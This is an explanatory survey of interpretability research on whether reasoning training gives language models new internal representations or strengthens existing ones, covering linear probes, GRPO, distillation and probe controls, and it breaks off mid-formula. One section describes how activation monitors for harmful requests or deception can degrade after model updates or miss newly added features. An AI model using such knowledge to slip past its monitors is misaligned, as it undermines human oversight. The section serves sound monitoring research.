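# Does reasoning training give a language model new internal representations or strengthen existing ones?

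## What it would mean for reasoning training to add a representation

A large language model is a neural network that learns from text to predict how a text continues. Since 2024, developers have put many such models through a further stage, reasoning training, which trains a model to write out and use a long chain of reasoning (a "chain of thought") before it answers. In *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained DeepSeek's V3 Base model this way. Its accuracy on the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a hard competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The base model is the model before reasoning training, even if its developer had already tuned it to follow instructions.

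Reasoning training could raise a model's score in two ways. It may add a representation, so that the trained network carries properties of a problem that the base model never carried. Or it may help the model make better use of what it already had. Researchers call this elicitation, which means making a model show an ability that it had but rarely used. Testing which explanation is right requires a definition of "new", and there are at least four.

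The running example is this problem: "Ana has 3 boxes of 12 pens and gives away 5. How many pens are left?" Current models solve it easily, but it is a useful example because its parts are easy to name.

### Tokens, layers and features

A model first cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. In the mid-sized model Llama-3.1-8B each vector has 4,096 numbers. The vectors then go through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: attention heads, which carry information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a small network that works on each token position separately. Neither part overwrites the vector. Each computes something from it and adds the result back in. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream:

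residual stream after layer ℓ = token's starting vector + everything that layers 1 to ℓ have added at that position

Anything a layer adds therefore stays available to every later layer, unless one of them cancels it. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at the final position into a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process. The choice is usually random, so the same prompt can lead to different answers.

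A feature is a property of the input, or of the computation under way, that these vectors carry. Researchers often model a feature as a direction in the space of possible vectors. The further a vector extends along that direction, the higher the feature's value. In the pens problem, 3, 12 and 5 are explicit features, which appear in the prompt, while 36 (3 × 12) and 31 (36 − 5) are derived features, which the model has to compute. Difficulty is a property of the whole problem. It isn't written in the prompt or produced by any step of the solution, but Lugoloobi and Russell (2025), in *LLMs Encode How Difficult Problems Are*, found it in models' activations. Their predictions from those activations correlated at about 0.88 with human difficulty ratings on American school competition problems.

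They used linear probes. To build one, a researcher collects problems for which the property is known, runs them through the model with its weights frozen, and records the activation vector x at one layer and one token position. The researcher then fits a weight vector w and an offset b so that w · x + b predicts the property, and tests the probe on problems not used in the fitting. The token position affects what the probe can detect. *A Shared Geometry of Difficulty in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) uses the last token of the prompt, when the model has processed the whole problem but has not yet written anything. A probe for the 36 in Ana's problem would need many problems of the same form with different numbers, because it must learn to predict the product of the two numbers in each problem.

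If a linear probe succeeds, the information can be read from the model's activations with a linear function. To find out whether the model uses that information, researchers have to intervene on the activations.

### Two kinds of reasoning training

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) trains a model on its own attempts, without specifying which reasoning to use. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how an automatic checker gives an attempt a reward of 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 otherwise, and training adjusts the weights to raise the average reward. The checker compares mathematics answers with a known solution and runs tests on code.

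The most common algorithm is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. In each update, the model writes a group of answers to the same question (Guo and colleagues used 16), and the checker scores them. The algorithm subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, which gives the answer's "advantage". If 4 of 16 answers to Ana's problem are 31, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. The update then makes the text of answers with positive advantage more likely and the rest less likely. The algorithm limits how much one update can gain by shifting an answer's probability, and it penalizes the model for drifting away from a reference copy. Guo and colleagues ran 10,400 steps on 32 questions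 each, or about 5.3 million attempts.

If all 16 answers are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so the correctness reward contributes nothing to the update. RLVR can therefore only strengthen what the model at least occasionally produces, though after many updates the model may produce things it would hardly ever have produced at the start.

Distillation has no such restriction, because a stronger model, the teacher, writes the reasoning texts. The student learns to predict them token by token, including passages it would never have written itself. DeepSeek made its widely studied distilled models by training existing Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 samples curated with DeepSeek-R1, with no reinforcement learning stage, as Tsatsos (2026) notes in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*. Findings about these models are therefore about imitation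 and may not hold for RLVR.

Because RLVR feeds on occasional successes, it matters how rare a base model's successes are. The usual measure is pass@k, the chance that at least one of k sampled answers to a problem is correct. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, gave the standard way to estimate it. Draw n answers, with n at least as large as k, and count the c correct ones. Then compute

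pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k)

and average over problems. C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a, so the fraction is the share of all possible k-answer selections that contain no correct answer. Say a model gets 2 of 10 answers right and k is 3. There are 120 ways to choose three answers, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so the estimate is 1 − 56/120, or about 0.53. The tempting shortcut, 1 − (1 − 0.2)³, gives 0.49. Chen and colleagues show that the shortcut is biased: it treats the measured success rate as the true one, and on average it comes out too low.

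Pass@1 and pass@k can be far apart. A model that solves a problem once in a hundred tries has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@256 of about 92%. The dispute that Yue and colleagues opened, over whether RLVR adds abilities at all, depends on comparing base and trained models at large k. But pass@k measures only behaviour, so it cannot identify the features behind a correct answer. In mathematics it also counts lucky answers, since two errors can cancel and still give the right result.

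### Four meanings of "new"

In the strictest sense, adding a representation means adding *new information*, so that the trained model's activations carry something no probe could recover from the base model's activations on the same text. For example, 36 might be unreadable at the last prompt token in the base model but readable there in the trained one. This standard is impossible to meet literally, since no experiment can test every probe. The prompt also determines the answer, so a powerful enough probe could read the 3 and the 12 from the activations and multiply them itself, making 36 appear readable in almost any model. The claim is therefore meaningful only for a restricted class of probes, in practice mostly linear ones.

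A weaker meaning is *stronger encoding*. The feature was readable before training and is more prominent afterward, as measured by probe accuracy or by the share of the activations' variance that it explains. For example, Lugoloobi and Russell trained a small mathematics model that already encoded human-rated difficulty. During training with GRPO, their probe for difficulty grew more accurate as the model's test scores rose.

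Training can also *repurpose* an existing feature by giving it a new effect on what the model does. Suppose the base model and the trained model encode a problem's difficulty equally well, but the base model always writes three lines while the trained model writes three pages when the problem is hard. A probe for difficulty would give the same reading on both models and miss the change. *Reasoning Models Don't Just Think Longer, They Move Differently* (2026) measures how well a probe at the last prompt token predicts difficulty and, separately, how closely difficulty correlates with the path that the activations take while the model writes. Reasoning models differed from their baselines in the path, most of all on competitive programming problems, but showed no matching advantage in the probe. This fits repurposing, though a correlation cannot establish it.

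Finally, training may change only when the model uses a feature, leaving the feature and its effect the same. This would be *new timing*. A base model that continues a textbook solution may well have a feature for "now check the result", because textbook authors check their results. A reasoning model might activate the same feature unprompted, just after writing 31. The title of *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) states this view.

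These meanings partly overlap. If an old feature now activates at times when it previously didn't, something in the network must trigger it, and that trigger might itself be new information in the strict sense. So a model's features can be old even though training added something, and much of the disagreement in this field comes from treating those two claims as incompatible.

### Prompt, weights and written text

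A feature in a reasoning model's activations can come from the prompt, the base model's weights, or the text the model has already written. In a word problem where someone has 3 boxes of 12 items and gives away 5, the prompt supplies those numbers. The base model's weights supply the knowledge that "boxes of" calls for multiplication and "gives away" calls for subtraction, and the ability to do both operations. Once the model has written "3 × 12 = 36", attention heads can copy the 36 to any later position, just as they can copy the 12 from the prompt.

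Whether the prompt already states a property and whether the base model already represents it are independent questions, though the shared word "already" makes them easy to confuse. The prompt does not state 36, for example, but a base model may compute it before it writes anything. Conversely, a prompt might mention that the pens are blue, while the base model's activations at the last token may no longer encode the colour. Evidence that reasoning models rely heavily on stated numbers would therefore not show that they rely on features the base model already had, and finding a feature in the base model would not show that it came from the prompt.

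The text a model writes creates a separate measurement problem. Suppose a probe finds 36 in a reasoning model halfway through its solution but not in the base model at the end of the prompt. The difference may not come from the weights, because only the reasoning model had 36 in its context. Giving both models the same tokens and probing the same positions isolates the effect of the weights. If each model writes its own text, a difference in probe results could come from the weights or the text.

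### The rival accounts

Guo and colleagues describe self-reflection, verification and changes of strategy as emerging during reinforcement learning without anyone demonstrating them. But they also conclude that pretrained models have substantial potential for complex reasoning, so their view is closer to the idea that training elicits abilities the model already has than the word "emerge" suggests.

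Yue and colleagues take the sharpening view, which holds that RLVR makes the model more likely to produce correct solutions that the base model could already produce, and that the base model limits what the trained model can solve. They do not apply this view to distillation, which they think can bring in patterns of reasoning from the teacher. *DeepSeekMath* had put forward a tentative version of the sharpening view in 2024.

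According to the elicitation account, the base model already has the mechanisms of reasoning but doesn't reliably use them at the right time. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) presents a recent version of this account, in which a few tokens are enough to trigger reasoning because the model learned from its training data to associate those tokens with reasoning.

By contrast, *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) argues for new components, attention heads that take on reasoning work during post-training (everything done to a model after its initial training on text). The survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (Hu, Gu and colleagues, 2026) summarises research in which supervised training and distillation produce many such heads and GRPO far fewer.

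The same survey describes a compositional account, in which reinforcement learning combines elementary skills into new procedures, provided that the model learned those skills in earlier training.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reasoning as State Transition* that training mainly improves the reasoning a model writes, and changes little about what the model represents when it first reads a problem. In their account, the content of the better reasoning moves the model's activations to a state from which the answer can be read.

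Several of these accounts can be true at once because they address different questions. Sharpening is a claim about which texts a model can produce, while new timing is a claim about features. The compositional account allows the procedure to be new even if every feature is old. A large jump in scores does not favour any of these accounts. If a solution has 20 steps, a model that gets each step right 70% of the time completes it about once in 1,250 attempts. If training raises that accuracy to 97% per step without adding any features, the model succeeds more than half the time. Evidence that distinguishes the accounts has to come from inside the model, or from training experiments in which the researcher controls what the base model could do.

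### Why monitors depend on the answer

Some developers and auditors use probes to detect harmful requests or deception from a model's activations. A probe built on a base model takes little work to reuse on its successors if they keep the base model's features. Tsatsos tested this for harmful requests on four base models and the models DeepSeek made from them by distillation. The direction separating unsafe from safe prompts rotated by 30 to 35 degrees, but the old probes worked about as well as before. Their AUC, the chance that a random unsafe prompt scores higher than a random safe one, changed by about 0.01 at most on the main test set.

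Other updates do more damage to frozen probes. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) put two models through several ordinary kinds of light fine-tuning, none of them reasoning training, and the AUC of frozen probes fell by 0.05 or more in 43% to 54% of cases. Duan also tested quantization, which stores a model's weights at lower numerical precision, and found that it rarely hurt a probe. Across all the updates, including quantization, probes for private information had drops of at least 0.05 in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for a refusal monitor built on XSTest, the same prompts that Tsatsos used. New probes trained on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the updates had usually changed how the information was represented rather than removed it.

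Both studies concern properties that the base model already represented, and for these the remedy is to refit the probe or realign the activations. If reasoning training adds a feature that the base model lacked, there is no old probe to refit. A feature dictionary learned from the base model, such as a sparse autoencoder's, would also have no entry for it. An auditor could therefore confirm that every existing monitor still worked and not discover the new feature.

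## How encoding strength is measured, and how probes mislead

Suppose reasoning training makes a model better at problems like Ana's, and a researcher wants to know whether the model now encodes 36 more strongly before it writes anything. The two usual measures, probe accuracy and share of variance explained, can give conflicting results. A probe can also score well without detecting the intended feature.

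### The two standard probes

For a yes-or-no property, such as whether a problem requires multiplication, the usual probe is a logistic classifier. It converts an activation vector x into a probability p:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(w · x + b)))

The researcher chooses the weights w and the offset b that minimize

−(1/N) Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + α‖w‖²

over N labelled examples, where y is 1 for yes and 0 for no. *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) uses this formula to test whether activations separate grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. The sum is large when the probe gives the right label a low probability, and α‖w‖² penalizes large weights. With three or more classes, the probe computes a score for each class and picks the highest.

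For a number, such as 36, the usual choice is ridge regression, which minimizes

Σ (y − w · x − b)² + α‖w‖²

Researchers often report a probe's result as R², the share of the variation in y that its predictions account for. An R² of 1 means the predictions are perfect, and 0 means they are no better than always guessing the mean of y.

A probe on one layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 4,096 weights, so with only 1,000 training examples it can usually fit any labels perfectly, even random ones. The penalty on large weights limits this memorization, and testing the probe on unseen problems exposes what remains.

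A successful probe does not establish what the model itself has worked out. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces a long debate over whether a probe reveals a model's knowledge or learns the task from the labels it is trained on. Since the prompt already determines the answer, the paper describes what the model's training can add as information that a restricted family of predictors can extract. If the predictors are linear, a rise in probe accuracy means that the answer has become easier to extract with a weighted sum of the model's activations.

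### Why accuracy and share of variance can disagree

Probe accuracy depends on how clearly a feature stands out from everything else that varies along the same direction. Accuracy can be high even when the feature is tiny, because the probe can multiply it by a large weight. The feature's share of variance, however, depends on how large it is compared with the whole activation vector.

A linear probe can score higher on a feature that accounts for far less of the variance in a model's activations. Suppose the total variance is 100. Feature A contributes 40, and unrelated activity along the same direction contributes another 40. Feature B contributes 0.1, with 0.001 of unrelated activity along its direction. An ideal linear probe reaches an R² of 0.5 for A (40/80) and 0.99 for B (0.1/0.101), so B looks far better encoded, even though A accounts for 40% of the total variance and B for 0.1%.

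*Beyond Decodability* (Shen, Bentum and colleagues, 2026) compared probe accuracy with encoding strength in wav2vec2, a speech model. Probes identified the speaker with 94.5% accuracy and the speech sound with 70.3%, each at its best layer, but speech sounds explained more of the variation in the activations than speaker identity did.

They measured this with an "encoding probe", which runs the regression in the opposite direction. An ordinary probe predicts a feature from the activations, while an encoding probe predicts the whole activation vector from a list of features. Its error is the unexplained variance:

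unexplained variance = Σ‖x − x̂‖² / Σ‖x − x̄‖² = 1 − R²

Here x̂ is the reconstructed vector and x̄ is the average vector. The researcher measures a feature's contribution by removing it from the regression, refitting, and recording how much the unexplained variance rises. The scores for all features are on the same scale, unlike probe accuracies for a 40-way and a 250-way classification.

Encoding probes also help with correlated features. In problems of Ana's form, bigger boxes usually mean a bigger product, so an ordinary probe for 36 could do fairly well by relying on how the activations represent the stated 12. An encoding probe can include 3, 12 and 36 together. If dropping 36 leaves the error unchanged, the stated numbers were enough to account for the activations. If the error rises, the activations carry something that a weighted sum of 3 and 12 does not capture. Shen and colleagues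 applied the same test to BERT, an older text model, where word identity and grammatical category overlap heavily. Dropping grammatical features raised the error even with word features still included, so the activations carried grammatical information beyond what the word features captured, though words contributed more.

When two features overlap and one is dropped, the other still explains the variance they share, so both can look unimportant. Shen and colleagues therefore also dropped features in pairs. A harder problem is that a feature described by more numbers can explain more variance for that reason alone. When they compressed their word features from 100 numbers to 25, as many as they used for acoustics, the measured contribution of the word features fell to about 57% of its original size. They consider the method most reliable for comparing the same feature across models.

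Studies of training need that comparison, and one of their own models shows why probe accuracy would not be enough. After they trained wav2vec2 to recognize speakers, probes could still identify speech sounds from its top layers at well above the baseline rate. But training had made those layers encode mostly speaker identity. Dropping speaker identity from the encoding probe left nearly all the variance there unexplained, while dropping speech sounds now made almost no difference.

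### A worked example: how long will the answer be?

A probe's raw score means little unless we know how well a simpler method would do and the best score any method could reach. *How Much is Left?* (Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues, 2026) reports both for one feature, the length of the answer a model is about to write. The researchers gave Llama-3.1-8B school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and trained a linear probe to predict the number of tokens in each answer from the activations at the last prompt token.

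The simplest baseline always predicts the median length. A stronger one is a ridge regression that uses only the prompt's length and its words, weighted by how distinctive they are (TF-IDF), not the activations.

No method that reads only the prompt can be perfect, because the same prompt yields answers of different lengths. To estimate this noise, Merzouk and colleagues drew ten answers to each of 1,319 problems and compared each answer's length with the median of the other nine. The average difference was 34.8 tokens. A method's share of the possible gain is then

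(error of constant guess − error of method) / (error of constant guess − noise floor)

For the probe this is (58.7 − 42.3) / (58.7 − 34.8), or about 69%.

| Prediction from | Mean error (tokens) | Share of possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess | 58.7 | 0% |
| Prompt length only | 52.4 | 26% |
| Prompt words only | 52.0 | 28% |
| Prompt length and words | 50.5 | 34% |
| Hidden-state probe | 42.3 | 69% |
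| Estimated noise floor | 34.8 | 100% |

A crude description of the prompt was therefore enough to achieve half of the probe's improvement over a constant guess. The other half is better evidence that the model had computed something about its coming answer, though a stronger predictor using only the prompt might achieve some of that half too.

The percentages depend on how the floor is estimated. Comparing each answer with the median of all ten, including itself, gives a floor of 30.0 tokens and lowers the probe's share to about 57%. The true floor lies between the two estimates. It also depends on how the model samples. If the model always chose the most likely token, every prompt would have one fixed answer length and the floor would be zero. A study that compares a base model with its reasoning-trained version would need a separate floor for each, since training can change how much a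 model's answers vary. Otherwise a probe might look more accurate after training only because the answers had become more predictable.

### Reasoning type or task format?

Surface cues can account for a probe's entire score, as Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) set out to show in *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*. They asked whether Qwen3-14B represents three types of reasoning differently: deduction (working out what must follow from given rules), induction (generalizing from observed patterns) and abduction (choosing the best explanation).

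They took 250 deductive problems from LogiQA 2.0, 250 inductive problems from the science questions in ARC-Challenge, and 250 abductive problems from αNLI. The LogiQA and ARC problems have four answer options, while the αNLI problems have two. They switched off the model's separate thinking stage, recorded its activations at the last prompt token and trained a logistic probe at every layer. At layer 32 of 40, the probe identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy on held-out problems.

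But each type came from a single benchmark, so a probe that recognized the benchmark would score just as well. The label "deductive" and the label "from LogiQA" apply to exactly the same problems. Restricting the test to the two four-option benchmarks barely reduced the accuracy, so differences in wording or topic were enough to separate them. (Sahoo and colleagues also report 33.3% accuracy for a classifier that saw only the number of options. That does not fit their design. Two options identify every abductive problem, and guessing on the rest gets half of them right, for about 67% overall.)

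Next they tried to remove format from the activations. They fitted a ridge regression that predicted each activation vector from the problem's benchmark, its number of options and the length of the model's response. They subtracted the predictions and trained new probes on the residuals. Accuracy fell to about 33.5%, against 33.3% by chance. They concluded that format explained the entire separation and that no reasoning-specific structure remained.

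The second half of that conclusion does not follow. Because every benchmark has one reasoning type, the benchmark variable in the regression is equivalent to the reasoning-type label. Apart from slight shrinkage due to the ridge penalty, the regression subtracts each group's average activation, which leaves all three groups with the same average. *LEACE* (2023), a paper on removing concepts from activations, proves that when every class has the same average, no linear classifier can achieve a lower expected loss than the best constant guess, for any convex loss, including logistic loss.

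A linear probe's average score for a class equals its score at the class's average activation. With a convex loss, the average loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score. So if all classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, and predicting that score for every example does at least as well as the probe. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) notes that an optimally fitted logistic probe must therefore give every example in its fitting data the same score.

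So Sahoo and colleagues would have found chance accuracy whatever the model represented. Suppose Qwen3-14B had a perfect feature for deduction, with a value of 1 on every LogiQA problem and 0 on all others. Its average would be 1 for LogiQA and 0 elsewhere, so subtracting the averages would erase the feature completely. Their result therefore can't show whether the model has such a feature.

Sahoo and colleagues partly concede this, noting that including the benchmark among the variables they remove may also remove genuine signal. They suggest removing only option count and response length, but leave this to future work. That version would probably not settle the matter either. LogiQA and ARC-Challenge have the same number of options, so the probe could still separate them by topic. Merzouk and colleagues also found that the activations at the end of a prompt already predict response length,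 so subtracting it may remove something the model computed about its upcoming response.

Two further experiments do not depend on the residuals. In one, Sahoo and colleagues wrote a description of each reasoning type and used the model's last-layer activations to find which description each written solution most resembled. The closest description was the intended type for 42.5% of solutions, against 33.3% expected by chance. They read this as a sign that the model reasons in much the same way on all three tasks. But with several hundred solutions, a nine-point difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and it could reflect a difference in reasoning or only in subject matter. The difference could also be small because comparing activations with three short descriptions is an insensitive way to detect the type of reasoning in a solution.

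The other experiment was causal. They added a steering vector, the difference between the average activations for two reasoning types, while the model attempted problems it had previously got wrong. This corrected 40.0% of them, compared with an average of 31.7% for 20 random directions of the same size. Five random directions did as well or better, which gives

p = (1 + 5) / (1 + 20) ≈ 0.286

The difference is not statistically significant, but the test was unlikely to detect a real difference. It used at most 15 problems, so 40.0% is at most six problems. With 20 random directions, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, so the targeted direction had to beat all 20 to reach significance at the 0.05 level.

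Sahoo and colleagues show that perfect probe accuracy across these benchmarks is no evidence that the model represents reasoning type. It is still unknown whether Qwen3-14B does. Testing this would require separating reasoning type from format, for instance by writing deductive and abductive questions about the same stories with the same number of options, then training the probe on one format and testing it on another.

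### Controls for a before-and-after comparison

Comparing a model before and after training removes some of these problems, since both versions can be tested on the same prompts, but not all of them. For example, training might make the model encode prompt length more strongly, and a probe meant to detect difficulty would then improve because long problems tend to be hard. Each of the following controls therefore has to cover both versions of the model.

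A network with random weights has learned nothing, but a probe can still succeed on it because the network turns different words into different vectors. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on BERT with probes on 100 randomly reinitialized copies. When the task was to classify film reviews as positive or negative, the probes on BERT did much better than guessing at every layer, but their results were not statistically distinguishable from those on the random copies at any layer.

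In another test, a ridge probe predicted the coordinates of places from their names in Pythia-160m, a small language model. The probe already reached an R² of about 0.45 on the names' token vectors before any layer had processed them. Its R² fell to about 0.38 when the vectors passed through random layers, and was slightly higher than that with the trained layers.

A random-model baseline separates information already stated in the prompt from information already present in the base model. The random model receives the prompt but has no learned knowledge, so its score estimates what the prompt alone provides. The base model's advantage over the random model then reflects pretraining, and any further gain in the trained model reflects reasoning training. Zhang and colleagues include a random model among the baselines in their study of reasoning training.

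A **surface baseline** measures how well a label can be predicted from the text alone, without the model. *Structured but Silent* (2026) reports probes on Llama 3.1 8B that classify the capabilities a query requires along three dimensions. The probes got all three right for 94.0% of ordinary queries, while a classifier that only counted words got all three right for 83.3%. On 220 queries with misleading wording, the probes scored 60.5% and the word counter 38.6%. The probes had clearly captured more than vocabulary, but they still lost about a third of their accuracy on the misleading queries.

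Word counts are a weak baseline for judging a probe. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (Kirin, 2026) used the first 48 tokens of a model's reasoning to predict whether its answer would be correct. A probe on the activations predicted this well, but a separate language model fine-tuned to make the same prediction from the text of those tokens did about as well. Much of the information the probe found was therefore also in the visible text.

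**Matched formats.** Nabi (2026), in *Beyond Fixed Directions*, used a probe to distinguish mathematics problems from factual questions in a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, and in a version trained by GRPO. In an initial dataset, prompt length alone separated the two types with 96.5% accuracy. After Nabi matched the lengths, accuracy from length alone fell to 64.8%, but a classifier based on prompt words still reached 96.0%. The probe scored 99.75% before GRPO and 99.5% after it, a difference of one example out of 400. These scores show that the distinction survived training, but they could not have shown it growing stronger because the probe had almost no room to improve.

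Hard questions produce more wrong answers, so Kirin's probe might have detected question difficulty instead of reasoning quality. To control for difficulty, Kirin compared correct and incorrect answers to the same question. The probe still scored the correct answer higher in 74% of 73 held-out pairs.

None of these controls shows that the model uses a feature. Merzouk and colleagues tested for a causal effect by adding their length direction to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at layer 24. Average answer length ranged from 155 to 283 tokens depending on the strength and sign of the steering, compared with 227 without it. But they didn't try random directions, so the effect may not be specific to this one. They also note that steering shows only that a direction *can* control length. Testing whether the model normally relies on the direction would require ablation, which means removing the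 natural variation along it and seeing what changes.

A null result from ablation is also hard to interpret, because networks often have backup components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives a minimal example in which two components each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either component is 1. Removing one component doesn't change the output, even though that component could produce it alone. The output stops depending on the input only when both are removed.

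To detect repurposing, a researcher would run the same ablation on the base model and the trained one, ablating random directions of equal size in each as a control. If the feature can be probed equally well in both models but ablating it lowers only the trained model's performance, training has probably given an old feature a new use. However, the base model may already have used the feature and had a backup that training removed.

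## Which features of an input are encoded most strongly

A network can learn two features equally well while one accounts for ten times as much of the variance in its activations as the other. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024) showed this in *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* by training small networks from scratch to compute several unrelated properties of the same input, each through a separate output. The researchers chose the properties, so they knew what each network had to compute and could check that it did so on unseen inputs.

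### Easy and hard features

Their simplest network had four hidden layers and read a list of zeros and ones. It had to report two features:

easy = A

hard = (W + X + Y + Z) mod 2

The easy feature is a copy of one input. The hard feature is 1 if an odd number of four other inputs are 1, so no single input helps predict it. The remaining inputs are noise. In Ana's problem, the stated 12 resembles the easy feature, and the derived 36 resembles the hard one.

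In *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a network computed both an easy feature and a hard one with perfect accuracy on held-out inputs by the end of training. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance in the last hidden layer, while the hard one explained around 5%.

Learning order accounts for part of the gap. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately and the hard one much later. But the variance due to the easy feature kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while the network was improving on the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained a network on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

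The rest of the gap has to do with how many ways there are to compute a hard feature. For example, a network can compute "exactly one of X and Y is 1" as "at least one, but not both" or as "X without Y, or Y without X", and the two routes leave different intermediate results in the hidden layers. A regression on the final answer alone misses much of this. When the researchers instead ran the regression on every possible pattern of the relevant inputs, and trained the hard feature first, the gap disappeared. A derived feature can therefore have a low share of variance partly because the network spreads the computation over intermediate results that were not measured.

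Rare features, present in 10% of examples, also explained less variance than equally difficult features present in half of them. Some of this difference may come from how variance is calculated. A yes-or-no feature present 10% of the time has a variance of 0.09, compared with 0.25 for one present half the time, so it would explain less even if the network separated "yes" from "no" just as widely.

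### The same test in transformers

Lampinen and colleagues repeated the experiment with small encoder-decoder transformers. Each model read a string of letters and then reported eight properties of the string, one after another, such as whether one group of letters matched a target exactly or whether the number of matching letters was odd. Just before the output, simpler features again explained more variance, as did features that the model reported earlier. The researchers shuffled the order of the answers between training runs, so difficulty does not explain the effect of position.

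The order could change elsewhere in the model. At the end of the encoder, properties that involved more letters tended to be encoded more strongly. In transformers trained on nested brackets, the maximum nesting depth explained the most variance at the end of the encoder, but the type of the first bracket, a much simpler property, explained the most near the output. With English sentences, a noun's identity explained more variance near the output than whether it was singular or plural, probably because identity has many possible values and grammatical number has only two.

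The bias towards simple features is only a tendency. One type of image network represented shape more strongly than colour, although it learned colour faster. The evidence for the bias also comes from models that were far smaller than current language models and were trained to classify inputs rather than to predict text.

### Strongly encoded features may not matter most

The variance a yes-or-no feature explains grows with the square of the distance between its "yes" and "no" activations. If one feature explains ten times as much variance as another, its "yes" and "no" activations are only about √10, or 3.2, times as far apart. The next layer can make up for that difference with weights about three times as large on the weaker feature.

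Lampinen and colleagues tested this by intervening on the simple network. For each feature, they computed the difference between the activations predicted for "present" and for "absent", then added or subtracted multiples of that difference. Although the hard feature accounted for around 5% of the variance, a large enough push along its direction flipped the hard answer for every test input, without changing the easy answers unless the push was extreme. Flipping the hard answers also took a smaller push than flipping the easy ones.

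Methods that look for variance can miss a feature that accounts for little of it. When the researchers kept only the two directions along which activations varied most, the network remained perfectly accurate on the easy feature, but its accuracy on the hard one fell to chance and stayed there until they kept at least four directions. They expect sparse autoencoders to share this bias because they are trained to minimize the squared error of their reconstructions, and large features contribute most to that error.

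Conversely, a feature can be easy to read at a position where the model does not use it. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, gave Qwen2.5-7B prompts that asked for the capital of the country where a given city lies. The model has to identify the country but never writes it. At the last token, a probe could read the country with 92% to 100% accuracy from layer 12 onwards. Yet when Merin replaced the model's whole state there with the state from another prompt, the answer did not change. The encoded country did affect the answer at an earlier position, where swapping only the part of the activations that encoded it produced the other country's capital 79 percentage points more often than swapping a random part.

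### Asking a model and probing it

Researchers don't control what a large language model learns, so they cannot match features as closely as in these small networks. Da Ros, Di Gaspero and Roitero (2025), in *Behavior and Representation in Open-Weight Large Language Models for Combinatorial Optimization*, instead graded features by how much work it takes to obtain them. They used four classic problems: packing items into as few bins as possible, colouring a graph so that connected nodes differ, scheduling jobs on machines, and filling a knapsack with the most valuable items it can carry. They presented each of the 1,341 instances as a bare data file, in ordinary English and in a code-like notation.

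Some features, such as the knapsack's capacity, appear in the instance. Others, such as which item is heaviest, take a little computation. The hardest to compute, such as the average weight, usually require arithmetic over the whole instance.

The researchers tested five open models: three Llama instruct models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters, and two OpenAI gpt-oss reasoning models with 20 and 120 billion. They asked each model for a feature's value and let it decline to answer. Separately, they ran the instance through the model without a question, averaged the last layer's activations over all tokens, and trained probes to predict the value from the average.

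When asked for features stated in an English prompt, all five models had an average error of zero on all four problems. The linear probe did worse, with an average error between about 22,000 and 46,000 for the knapsack's capacity. But a model can't always find a number that is in the prompt. When bin-packing instances came as bare data files, even gpt-oss-120b had an average error of 314 on the stated features, presumably because nothing in the file labels the numbers.

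With the most demanding features, the Llama models did much worse than the probes. These are the average errors for instances in English:

| Model | Bin packing: asked | Bin packing: linear probe | Graph colouring: asked | Graph colouring: linear probe | Knapsack: asked | Knapsack: linear probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 115.00 | 1.55 | 220.02 | 1.79 | 240.48 | 5.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 36.54 | 2.13 | 43.10 | 1.86 | 251.33 | 5.91 |
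| Llama 3.3 70B | 23.10 | 3.37 | 13.06 | 1.83 | 43.24 | 5.97 |
| gpt-oss-20b | – | 4.44 | 0.005 | 1.67 | 0.86 | 6.07 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 4.39 | 4.02 | 0.094 | 1.78 | 0.00 | 5.90 |

The gpt-oss models look far better, but they often declined to answer questions about these features, so their average error covers only the questions they answered. The missing value for gpt-oss-20b probably means it never gave a number. When the gpt-oss models did answer, they were much more accurate than the probe on graph colouring and the knapsack problem.

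The errors are in each feature's own units, so they cannot show which feature a model encodes most strongly. An error of 22,000 may be small for a capacity but would be absurdly large for an average weight. The table supports comparisons only within one problem, either between asking a model and probing it or between models.

Averaging the activations raises another difficulty, because it can do the arithmetic for the model. Suppose the vector at each number's token contains that number n multiplied by a fixed direction v. The average over all T tokens then contains

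(1/T) Σ n · v

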